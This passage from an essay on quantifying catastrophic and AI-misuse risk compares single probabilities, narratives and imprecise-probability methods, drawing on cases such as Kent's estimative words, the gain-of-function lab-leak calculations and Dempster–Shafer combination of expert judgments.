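The answer is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. Roughly 99% of it comes from the second term, which the model provides no information about.

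A 1% chance of a serious flaw may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. As a rough guide to how often people make simple arithmetic errors when lives depend on the result, they cite hospital drug charts, where about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong. More complex calculations also go wrong. *Can We Trust PSA?* tests a standard shortcut used by most nuclear risk assessment software and finds that it gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

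The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 relied on a bad model. Its designers, experts in a hard science who knew what was at stake, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the role of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a faulty theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. One statistical analysis of retractions suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 published papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

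Particle physics provides striking examples. Some people feared that colliders might destroy the Earth, and one safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being unsound, more than a million times the risk it was supposed to establish. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of such probabilities for a disaster at the larger collider near Geneva.

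The Brookhaven argument did have a gap, which two researchers noticed after the collider had run for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone able to do the analysis must live on a planet that has survived. When the researchers corrected for this, they got an even lower figure, under one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

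A flawed model could also overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that there is very little room below one in a billion, so almost any other value will be higher. The formula therefore matters for tiny probabilities but hardly changes moderate ones. If a model gives a 2% chance of an attack, has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 10%, the total is 2.08%. The estimates that the formula changes most are usually the reassuring ones. It is a good reason to distrust a developer who puts the danger from a new AI model at one in 100 million, but it gives little support to a critic who thinks an estimate of 5% is alarmist.

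A more serious difficulty is that the correction rests on a guess about the risk in the flawed case. If that risk is one in 10,000 rather than 1%, the total in the first example falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000. Nobody has evidence for either figure, and Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. They think crude estimates are enough to show when a reader shouldn't take a report's figure at face value. They also apply the formula to their own approach. In their worked example, even if there is a 90% chance that the approach is mistaken and the reader should simply have believed a report's figure of one in a billion, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

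They would keep the calculations but have other people repeat them, have a "red team" argue for danger, and look for separate arguments for the same conclusion. If a second argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and its flaws are unrelated to the first's, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. With the other inputs unchanged, that brings the total back down to about two in a million. But two models of AI misuse built on the same specialists' guesses are not separate arguments.

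### Reasons that the public can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against numbers in AI policy, focusing on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as when an insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers. The second is to use a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. The third is to use judgment, which is all a forecaster has without cases or a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting numbers as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

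Narayanan and Kapoor find neither past cases nor a theory from which to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. They argue that extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution provide no basis for estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Estimates therefore rest on judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a months-long tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median trained forecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the participants' written reasons resembled the speculation anyone might engage in. They also would not trust whichever group has the better record on other questions, because they think nobody can score forecasts of such rare events.

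Another argument concerns legitimacy. People can ignore unexplained odds on a horse race, but a government that acts on a forecast imposes it on everybody, including people who reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The people who would lose by such a ban deserve a reason for it, which a 10% estimate from some experts does not provide.

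They still accept that people can in principle put probabilities on unique events, and they don't object to companies using such forecasts privately. They favour forecasts of nearer, better-defined outcomes, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effect on jobs, and want every forecaster to explain their method and evidence. For extinction, they recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

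The argument about grounds applies only in part to misuse, because some kinds of misuse, such as phishing, have plenty of past cases. At some steps, experiments can stand in for theory. For example, an engineer can test whether a program written with AI gets past a hospital's antivirus software, and a trial can compare how well novices do a task with and without a chatbot. For other steps, such as how many people will attempt a biological attack, there are no past cases or tests. A reader can apply the three-way test to each step to decide which numbers in a model to believe, but reliable numbers for some steps don't make the total reliable. If an analyst has measured four steps to within 20% and guessed the fifth to within a factor of 100, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 100.

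The argument from legitimacy applies to AI misuse almost unchanged. People who want to restrict open models often worry about misuse, because nobody can recall a model once criminals have copied it. Identity checks and refusals to answer biologists' questions also burden people who have done nothing wrong.

But a demand for public reasons doesn't favour stories over numbers. A vivid account of an attack gives citizens no reason to think it likely, whereas a model that lists its steps, with a figure and a source for each, gives them specific claims to dispute. Such a model comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of forecasters than a scenario does, and much closer than a bare "5%". Their case is strongest against a single overall figure given without supporting reasoning.

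They concede that forecasters may underestimate extinction risk as well as overestimate it, but set this aside because the people who want restrictions must justify their numbers. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, takes nearly the opposite view of the same risk, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the smaller the probability at which people should take it seriously, so the people who dismiss it need the stronger case. More evidence about the probability wouldn't settle this, because two people who both accepted 1% could still disagree about whether it is worse to restrict people needlessly or to leave them unprotected.

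### What safety engineers would keep

Some engineers who work with quantitative risk analysis have similar doubts. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae and colleagues searched for evidence that the practice does what its users claim. They concluded that its total risk figures aren't accurate enough to rely on, mainly because teams that analysed the same plant from the same data have reached very different answers. Nobody has properly tested whether it improves safety more than cheaper methods without numbers. Rae and colleagues find it plausible that the exercise has some use, but they think this would be a weak defence of such an expensive technique.

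Part of their explanation is that experience rarely reveals errors in these estimates. Forty years without an accident at a plant barely test a prediction of one accident in a million years. Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012) observed in an earlier paper, *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment*, that logical reasoning supports public faith in risk estimates but empirical evidence does not.

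Even so, Rae and colleagues write that they "cannot say" that people should not do quantitative risk analysis. They believe that good quantitative analysis probably helps engineers design safer systems, and that a well-regulated industry has to assess the size of its risks somehow. They recommend scepticism about each individual analysis and offer a scale for grading them. The lowest level is for analyses too poorly documented to reconstruct. The next is for analyses whose errors outweigh the uncertainty they were meant to study. Warning signs at that level include missing causal paths and results suspiciously close to the official target. They add that many of the same flaws occur in analyses without numbers, which they do not recommend as a replacement.

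Their paper also reports two defences of the practice. In 2004, George Apostolakis argued that analysts need numbers to set priorities among scenarios, combine work from different disciplines and find where more research would help, though he declined to defend the overall figure. Terje Aven and a colleague, Heide, doubt that analysts can estimate a true risk accurately in practice, but think that a probability can still be sound as a degree of belief. On that reading, "one in a million" is an honest statement of somebody's belief, and a regulator who compares it with a safety limit has misunderstood it.

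If so, much depends on whose state of mind it is. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, ask when an expert's opinion about safety deserves more weight than anyone else's. They find a plausible case for this only where the expert understands a local chain of cause and effect, and they think expertise is weakest where both the historical record and the causes are obscure. A security specialist can say with some authority whether a particular program would get through a hospital's defences, but with much less authority how many gangs will try it next year. Rae and Alexander would still consult several experts and combine their answers, which seems to help, but they found no evidence that elaborate mathematical processing works better than a simple combination.

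The safety consultant Keith Miller makes the broadest objection. After twenty years of studying the errors in such models, Miller argues in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* that all risk prediction, as distinct from statistics about the past, distorts people's understanding. Miller would instead have engineers show by well-reasoned argument that they have reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is the British standard. Miller also objects to coloured charts that rate risks as high, medium or low instead of giving numbers, because they leave just as much room for subjective choices.

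### Deciding without a number

Someone applying a "reasonably practicable" standard must still weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, which depends on how likely the accident is. This need to judge likelihood is the most general reply to the sceptics. Price argues that when people can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have no alternative to rough and contested probabilities.

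Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100. A sceptic can cite the managers' figure as a perfect example of false precision, but the engineers' rough estimate was worth taking seriously, even though they had no large body of launches to count either. Anyone who ignored both figures would still have had to decide whether to launch.

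A decision can imply a probability even if nobody has written one down. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company $50 million a year and guard against an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. On cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the annual chance of the attack by at least half a percentage point. If the company considers only cost and declines, it is acting as though the reduction would be smaller than that.

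The sceptic can answer that the argument from unavoidable choice yields only a threshold. The company's directors don't need a best estimate, because they only have to judge whether the probability is above or below one in 200. They may also have rejected the safeguard for other reasons, such as their users' privacy. And some precautions are cheap enough to be worth taking at any plausible probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. This reply seems right, so the argument doesn't justify announcing a figure of 0.7%, though it does justify asking the directors which side of the threshold they think the probability is on, and why. The question becomes hard when a measure is expensive and the credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

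Uncertainty also weakens the case that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI, yet they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. This is a forecast without a number, and they leave its defence to a later essay. A policy that does some good when the danger is negligible may be far too weak if the danger is large, and anyone who calls a large danger too unlikely to plan for has made an estimate.

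## The case that explicit numbers expose disagreements that narratives conceal

Defenders of explicit numbers argue that people estimate a danger whether or not they write a number down, and that others can challenge the estimate only once they know what it is. This argument doesn't require a figure for an unprecedented attack to be accurate. Two experts who both write "a real danger" may go on thinking that they agree, but if they write "2%" and "40%", they will find out that they disagree.

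### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 American intelligence officials had to judge whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. About twenty specialists worked on the draft, a board of senior analysts reviewed it, and the final text told policymakers to consider an attack a "serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) recounts that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff then asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, and each had a different figure in mind, from 20% to 80%.

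Everyone on the board had approved the sentence, and its wording fitted all their views, so no reviewer could have found the disagreement by reading it. No attack came, but that doesn't show who was right, since even the colleague who put the probability of an attack at 80% allowed a one-in-five chance that there would be none.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a chart to give such phrases fixed meanings. They abandoned their first version, which had 11 phrases, because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five levels, each with a margin. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6.

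Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted, and one accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". They liked phrases such as "may well" because a writer could hint at odds without having evidence for them, which Kent considered fudging. But he conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. The chart never became an official glossary, and according to a CIA note introducing Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify "did not prevail".

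Kent thought that on many of the most important questions, an analyst could say only that an event was neither certain nor impossible. In those cases he wanted the analyst to write "possible", with no adjective and no odds. An analyst of AI misuse who followed his rule would give odds for a phishing campaign but might well refuse to give any for an engineered pandemic.

### Deciding, comparing and revising

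Words can also obscure what kind of judgment an expert is making. An adviser who calls a risk "unacceptable" may think that the attack is likely, that it would be terrible, or that preventing it would be cheap. Paté-Cornell objects to qualitative assessments partly because they often mix facts with preferences in this way. With separate figures for probability and loss, readers can apply their own attitudes to risk. She also argues that nobody can rationally compare risks described only in adjectives. George Apostolakis makes a similar case for using numbers to set priorities. Paté-Cornell thinks ignoring a rare but grave event is a serious decision that somebody should at least make explicitly. Several near misses preceded the 2010 blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the crew hoped that the well, which had not yet failed, would not fail on their watch. A written probability would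 not have prevented the blowout, but somebody would have had to explain leaving it unchanged after each near miss.

Numbers also help people see which disagreements matter. On cost alone, a safeguard is worth buying if the annual chance of an attack is above its break-even value:

*break-even chance = annual cost ÷ (share of attacks prevented × harm per attack)*

A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and would prevent half of all $10 billion attacks breaks even if the chance of such an attack is 1% a year. Suppose three advisers put the chance at 0.1%, 3% and 20%. The second and third differ by a factor of almost seven, but both would buy the safeguard, so the company's directors don't need to settle that disagreement. They should question the first adviser, who would not buy it. If the safeguard would prevent only a tenth of attacks, the break-even chance rises to 5% and the second adviser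 would not buy it either, so it would also be worth finding out how well the safeguard works. If the advisers had written only "low", "significant" and "high", the directors could not have told which disagreements affected the decision.

People can also revise a number as evidence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the 2022 extinction tournament because a repeat might produce different figures. Some forecasters reply that a probability should change when the world does. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. In late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that Kent had asked analysts not to use. One success is little evidence about forecasts of AI misuse, for which there is no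 equivalent of satellite photographs of troops. But readers could see how much the crowd's estimate had changed, and when.

Analysts can state beforehand how much a result would change their estimates. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that chatbots give novices real help with some step of an attack, and another thinks 60%. Both accept that a planned trial would detect help 80% of the time if it exists and would wrongly report it 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the trial finds help, the first should move to 47% and the second to 92%. If it finds none, they should move to about 2% and 25%. They would still disagree, but neither could claim afterwards that the result had fitted their view all along.

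### Two calculations of one risk

The argument over laboratory-modified influenza viruses is a good test of these claims because both sides published their calculations. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had altered an avian influenza virus so it could pass between mammals. Supporters of such research thought it would help health agencies prepare for natural pandemics, and critics feared that an accident would start one. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for the research.

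That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that extensive qualitative arguments on both sides had failed to resolve the matter. They wanted numbers in place of "unquantified and unverifiable assurances" that particular laboratories were safe, and offered an illustrative calculation. US records showed four accidental infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models and a simulation put the chance that one such infection would spread around the world at 5% to 60%.

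*0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001*

*0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012*

They rounded this to a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did the work. They also gave five reasons why their numbers might be too high and three why they might be too low, and asked others to challenge and modify them.

Fouchier first responded at a symposium that month, saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Within weeks he published his own numbers in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same US records and the same range of 5% to 60%, then reduced the risk for each precaution at his laboratory. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would happen far less than once in 33 billion years.

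The table compares the two calculations. Fouchier calculated his figures per worker, so the table shows them multiplied by ten, the number of people who had access to his laboratory.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections on record | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Under 1 in 70,000 worker-years | 14 |
| Extra safety measures | No adjustment | Risk falls 10-fold | 10 |
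| Vaccination of staff | No adjustment | 65% protection | 3 |
| Drugs after an exposure | No adjustment | 80% protection | 5 |
| Chance that an infection spreads, before adjustments | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | 1 |
| Infected worker gives off less virus | No adjustment | Risk falls 100-fold | 100 |
| Quarantine | No separate adjustment | Risk falls 100-fold | 100 |
| Virus spreads less easily | No adjustment | Risk falls 2-fold | 2 |
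| **Result per laboratory-year** | **1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000** | **1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion** | **About 40 million** |

The ratio of 14 in the first row comes from two choices Fouchier made. He excluded all four recorded infections because none involved a virus, and treated the resulting zero as "less than one". He also counted by worker, and his laboratory had 10 people, while the average laboratory in the records had 34.

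The two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Fouchier based the quarantine factor on contacts, since an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days and a quarantined worker would meet one or none. The other was an assumption he called conservative. Without the arithmetic, one side would have written that an accident could plausibly start a pandemic, and the other that modern precautions make the risk negligible. An outsider would not have known that so much depended on how infectious a vaccinated, treated worker would be.

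### Changing one input at a time

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, went through Fouchier's inputs in order. They called the factor of 10 for extra safety measures "arbitrary". For the amount of virus an infected worker gives off, they cited clinical studies suggesting a 5- to 8-fold reduction, not 100-fold. They argued that the adjustments for vaccines and drugs counted the same protection twice, because many of the workers in the historical records already had both. They also noted that with no recorded cases, the usual 95% limit on the rate is three times the figure Fouchier used.

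Anyone can try these changes. Replacing the first factor of 100 with 8 shortens Fouchier's 33 billion years to about 2.6 billion. Also removing the adjustments for vaccines and drugs at the infection step, and applying the 95% limit, brings it to roughly 60 million years. Most people would still call that risk negligible, so Fouchier's conclusion holds even if all three reasonable criticisms are accepted in full. That would have been hard to guess from reading the criticisms.

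In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) used Fouchier's estimate of the chance of an infection, one in a million per laboratory per year, even though he thought it much too low. He assumed that an infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. This gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and Klotz remarked that no ethics board would approve a study on those terms. If Fouchier's adjusted chance of spread, about one in 100,000, replaces the 10%, the 14 deaths become 0.0014. The two men could therefore have stopped arguing about the chance of an infection and concentrated on the chance that it would spread.

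Published inputs also let readers catch arithmetic errors, which they could not do with a scenario in which "millions could die." Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They reported a result of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million is probably a misprint, because their later figure of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year follows from 20 million.

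The break-even calculation works here too. Suppose one laboratory's research would save 100 more lives a year than the same money spent elsewhere. If a pandemic would kill 17 million people, the research does more harm than good when its annual chance of causing one exceeds about one in 170,000. If it would kill 1.6 billion, the break-even chance is one in 16 million. Both values lie between the two sides' estimates of that chance. Fouchier and his critics argued at length about how deadly the altered virus would be, but with these figures, settling that question would not have changed either side's decision.

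### Whether anyone moved

The numbers had little visible effect on the people who published them. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, granted that his factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from stealing one. He offered no new total and did not change his conclusion. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for extra precautions, and that an altered virus might be harmless to people, but they thought this would reduce the risk only modestly. In comments printed in the National Institutes of Health's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), Klotz complained that Fouchier had never addressed his calculation of deaths. That was unfair, since Fouchier had disputed the number of laboratories,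 the chance of spread and the death toll.

The dispute did become more specific. By April the two sides were arguing about whether a factor of 10 was right, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had named data that would help, such as accident counts by type of laboratory. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, was less hopeful, because the parties also disagreed about what counted as evidence. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed several safety lapses. Fouchier couldn't see how they affected his figures, since nobody had been infected, while his critics thought they showed that safety procedures fail in general. Rozell expected an official risk analysis to give the two sides a common language but doubted that it would settle anything.

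The government's funding pause began before Lipsitch and Inglesby published their figures, so the figures can't have caused it. The National Institutes of Health then paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an independent analysis, under a contract worth $1.1 million according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the government's advisers that the analysis measured how much riskier work on altered viruses was than work on natural ones, and that it covered security risks only semi-quantitatively.

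Readers wanted an absolute figure anyway, and Gryphon's report gave one. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, a 2022 magazine article, Gryphon expected an accidental infection at a US influenza or coronavirus laboratory every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a one in 250 chance that it would lead to a pandemic. That implies a roughly 0.05% to 0.13% chance of such a pandemic each year. Casagrande told the magazine that the team gave absolute figures because it "had to", and that its report explained why doing so was a bad idea.

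People reuse such figures without their explanations. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from Gryphon's range for accidents and doubles it to allow for deliberate misuse, because Gryphon had judged the two risks about equally serious. This turns a rough comparison into a factor of two. That factor is the most important number in the calculation for anyone interested in misuse, and it has the least evidence behind it.

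Gryphon's report was also 1,021 pages long. Klotz audited one chapter in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2016). He reduced the chance of a pandemic over 100 laboratory-years to 0.4 times a single unknown, the annual chance of an infection in one laboratory, and wrote that Gryphon "basically guesses" its value. But Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist and risk analyst who advised on the process, told Undark that the report as a whole was "essentially unauditable", much as the Lewis panel had found with the reactor safety study. Casagrande wondered in hindsight whether two pages would have worked better, since people could find support for any position in such a long report. The argument that numbers can be audited is much stronger for an eight-line calculation than for a thousand-page one.

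The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016) drew on Gryphon's results. Funding resumed the following year under new rules that required officials to review a risk-benefit analysis of each proposal before recommending it. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for something similar. But as of 2022 the officials deliberated in private, so outsiders could not check their inputs. Rozell told Undark that the policy had ended up close to where it started, and wondered whether the exercise had been a "fig leaf" for a decision already made.

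### A row missing from the table

The table has a row for every precaution that Fouchier listed, but the rows don't show the largest problem with his calculation, which is that he multiplied the precautions together as though each would work or fail independently. Lipsitch and Inglesby observed that several of them depend on somebody noticing the exposure. A worker who doesn't know about an infection won't take drugs or go into quarantine. The precautions also protect only the laboratory that has them. In three of the CDC's lapses, staff had sent dangerous material to other laboratories, believing it was harmless.

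Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed (Rozell cites a study that put the chance at 5% to 15%), and that in those cases neither drugs nor quarantine slows the spread. Keeping Fouchier's allowance for a less transmissible virus, the chance that an infection spreads is then at least:

*0.1 × 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.25%*

*0.1 × 0.60 ÷ 2 = 3%*

Fouchier's own range was 0.00025% to 0.003%. The change raises the risk a thousandfold, ten times as much as removing either factor of 100. This is the same problem as the control rods in the reactor study. Two specialists could have argued about the factors of 100 for years without noticing this problem.

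Defenders of numbers can fairly reply that Lipsitch and Inglesby were able to find the error because Fouchier had written out every step. An assurance that the laboratory took many precautions would have contained the same error and been harder to challenge. But they found the error by thinking about how accidents had happened, and they explained it in words. The table might even have distracted them, as the shortened fault trees distracted the students.

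A single overall probability can conceal disagreement as well as "serious possibility" did. Suppose two experts both put the annual chance of some attack at 1%. One expects an attempt every 50 years, by skilled people who succeed half the time. The other expects an attempt every year, by amateurs who succeed once in a hundred tries. If a new AI model raised the amateurs' success rate to 10%, the second expert's estimate would rise to 10% a year, while the first expert's might not change. They would discover this difference only if someone asked how often they expected attempts and how often they expected them to succeed, as well as for the overall probability.

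Somebody has to choose the parts that experts estimate, and that choice can hide disagreements. Experts who fill in the same four factors for SaferAI can disagree about attempts and success rates, but an expert who thinks one successful attack would inspire others has nowhere to record that view. Each expert could instead draw a model before seeing anyone else's. They would then be more likely to notice a missing factor, but they would have to work out which parts of their models correspond before comparing any numbers.

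## The case for stating ignorance instead of a single probability

A single probability can also hide how much an analyst knows, since one who has studied hundreds of attacks and one who is guessing may both write "1% a year". The third group agrees with the sceptics that such a figure can mislead, but blames the use of a single probability rather than numbers in general.

An analyst can express ignorance numerically in at least four ways. One is to give bounds, as the Lewis panel preferred for the control rods. Another is to keep a set of probabilities compatible with the evidence, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. A third is to report two numbers, belief, which measures how far the evidence supports an event, and plausibility, which measures how far the evidence leaves the event open. A fourth is to keep one probability and rate the evidence behind it.

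### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might go by the sides you have seen and say 1/3.

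| Form | Report on the chance of a star |
|---|---|
| Single probability | 1/3 |
| Bounds | Between 1/6 and 4/6 |
| Set of probabilities | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on the hidden sides |
| Belief and plausibility | Belief 1/6, plausibility 4/6 |
| Probability with a rating | 1/3, on weak evidence, because half the sides are hidden |

Belief and plausibility match the bounds here, but Lohn warns that they may not work as bounds on a probability when sources conflict.

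A set of probability distributions can contain information that upper and lower bounds leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so is the chance of drawing yellow. An analyst who kept only those bounds might plan for both chances being 2/3, which is impossible. The set excludes that case because the two chances add up to 2/3 in every distribution it contains. An analyst could make the same mistake with a model in which 200 gangs can attack either hospitals or banks, but not both at once.

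### Two ways to mean 25%

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is the expert's ignorance. The three add up to one, as in the die's triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

*belief = C*

*plausibility = C + I*

*probability = C ÷ (C + N)*

One group in a study that Lohn cites put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25. That could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], the view of someone who claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is down to chance, which makes belief and plausibility both 0.25. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the view of someone with almost no evidence either way, which makes belief 0.001 and plausibility 0.997. A policymaker who hears the first has little reason to wait for more research and can decide now whether protection is worth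 its price. The second is a reason to fund research, and perhaps cheap precautions in the meantime.

People whose probabilities are far apart could still agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptical group in the same study gave a probability of 0.001, 250 times lower than the other group's 0.25. Both probabilities can come from the same belief that a catastrophe will happen, since [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.001 and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 0.25. Two people with these views would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that the real groups were like this, because their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody had asked them about it directly. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event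 will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The questions are better than the formula for probability, which leaves ignorance out. The two triplets have the same probability, 0.25, only under that formula. If the analyst split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead, the first would still give 0.25 but the second would give 0.499. The formula also gives a probability of 100% when an expert has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75]. Lohn suggests that such a person may say "probability" and mean belief. That is quite likely, but it is also a reason not to convert triplets into probabilities.

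Plausibility also has to be used carefully, because any scenario that nobody has examined has a plausibility near 1. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so encourage stronger action. But a government that acted on plausibility alone would have to guard against every unexamined scenario, and the people it restricted could fairly ask for a better reason.

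### Combining two experts

Lohn works through several readings of a case in which expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. In one, each expert assigns the rest to there being no catastrophe and nothing to ignorance, so the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying each of A's nonzero values by each of B's gives four combinations.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
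|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree in the combinations weighted 0.03 and 0.68. The other two combinations add up to 0.29, which is the amount of conflict between the experts. The two best-known rules treat this conflict differently.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict. A catastrophe can't both happen and not happen, so the rule treats the contradictory combinations as impossible and scales up the rest by dividing by 0.71:

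*Dempster: [0.03 ÷ 0.71, 0.68 ÷ 0.71, 0] = [0.042, 0.958, 0]*

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, on the view that if two experts contradict each other, nobody knows which of them to trust:

*Yager: [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]*

Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.03 but a plausibility of 0.32, because it treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance. Dempster's rule suits experts who have independent and sound evidence, while Yager's suits experts who contradict each other because neither knows enough.

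The choice of rule matters less than what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they meant ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. These don't conflict, so the rules give the same result, a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. The same two statements, "15%" and "20%", can therefore yield a combined belief of 3% or 32%. Similarly, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone in court, the other 20% is not evidence of innocence.

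Lohn also tries a case in which an analyst treats both experts as only 30% reliable and assigns the remaining 70% to ignorance. The conflict falls to 0.026, and the two rules give nearly the same result, with a belief of about 0.08 and a plausibility of about 0.58.

Both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. With equal weights, this method takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to one. In the 30% case it gives a belief of 0.052, between the experts' figures of 0.045 and 0.06, whereas Dempster's rule gives a belief higher than either. Specialists on AI misuse mostly read the same few trials and test results, so pooling is probably the safer way to combine their estimates.

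Dempster's rule can also produce a paradox, for which Lohn cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither has ruled out, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. This happens because the rule takes each doctor's zero literally. If an analyst treats both doctors as 90% reliable, belief in a tumour falls to about 1%. But the analyst has to choose the 90%, and the answer depends heavily on it.

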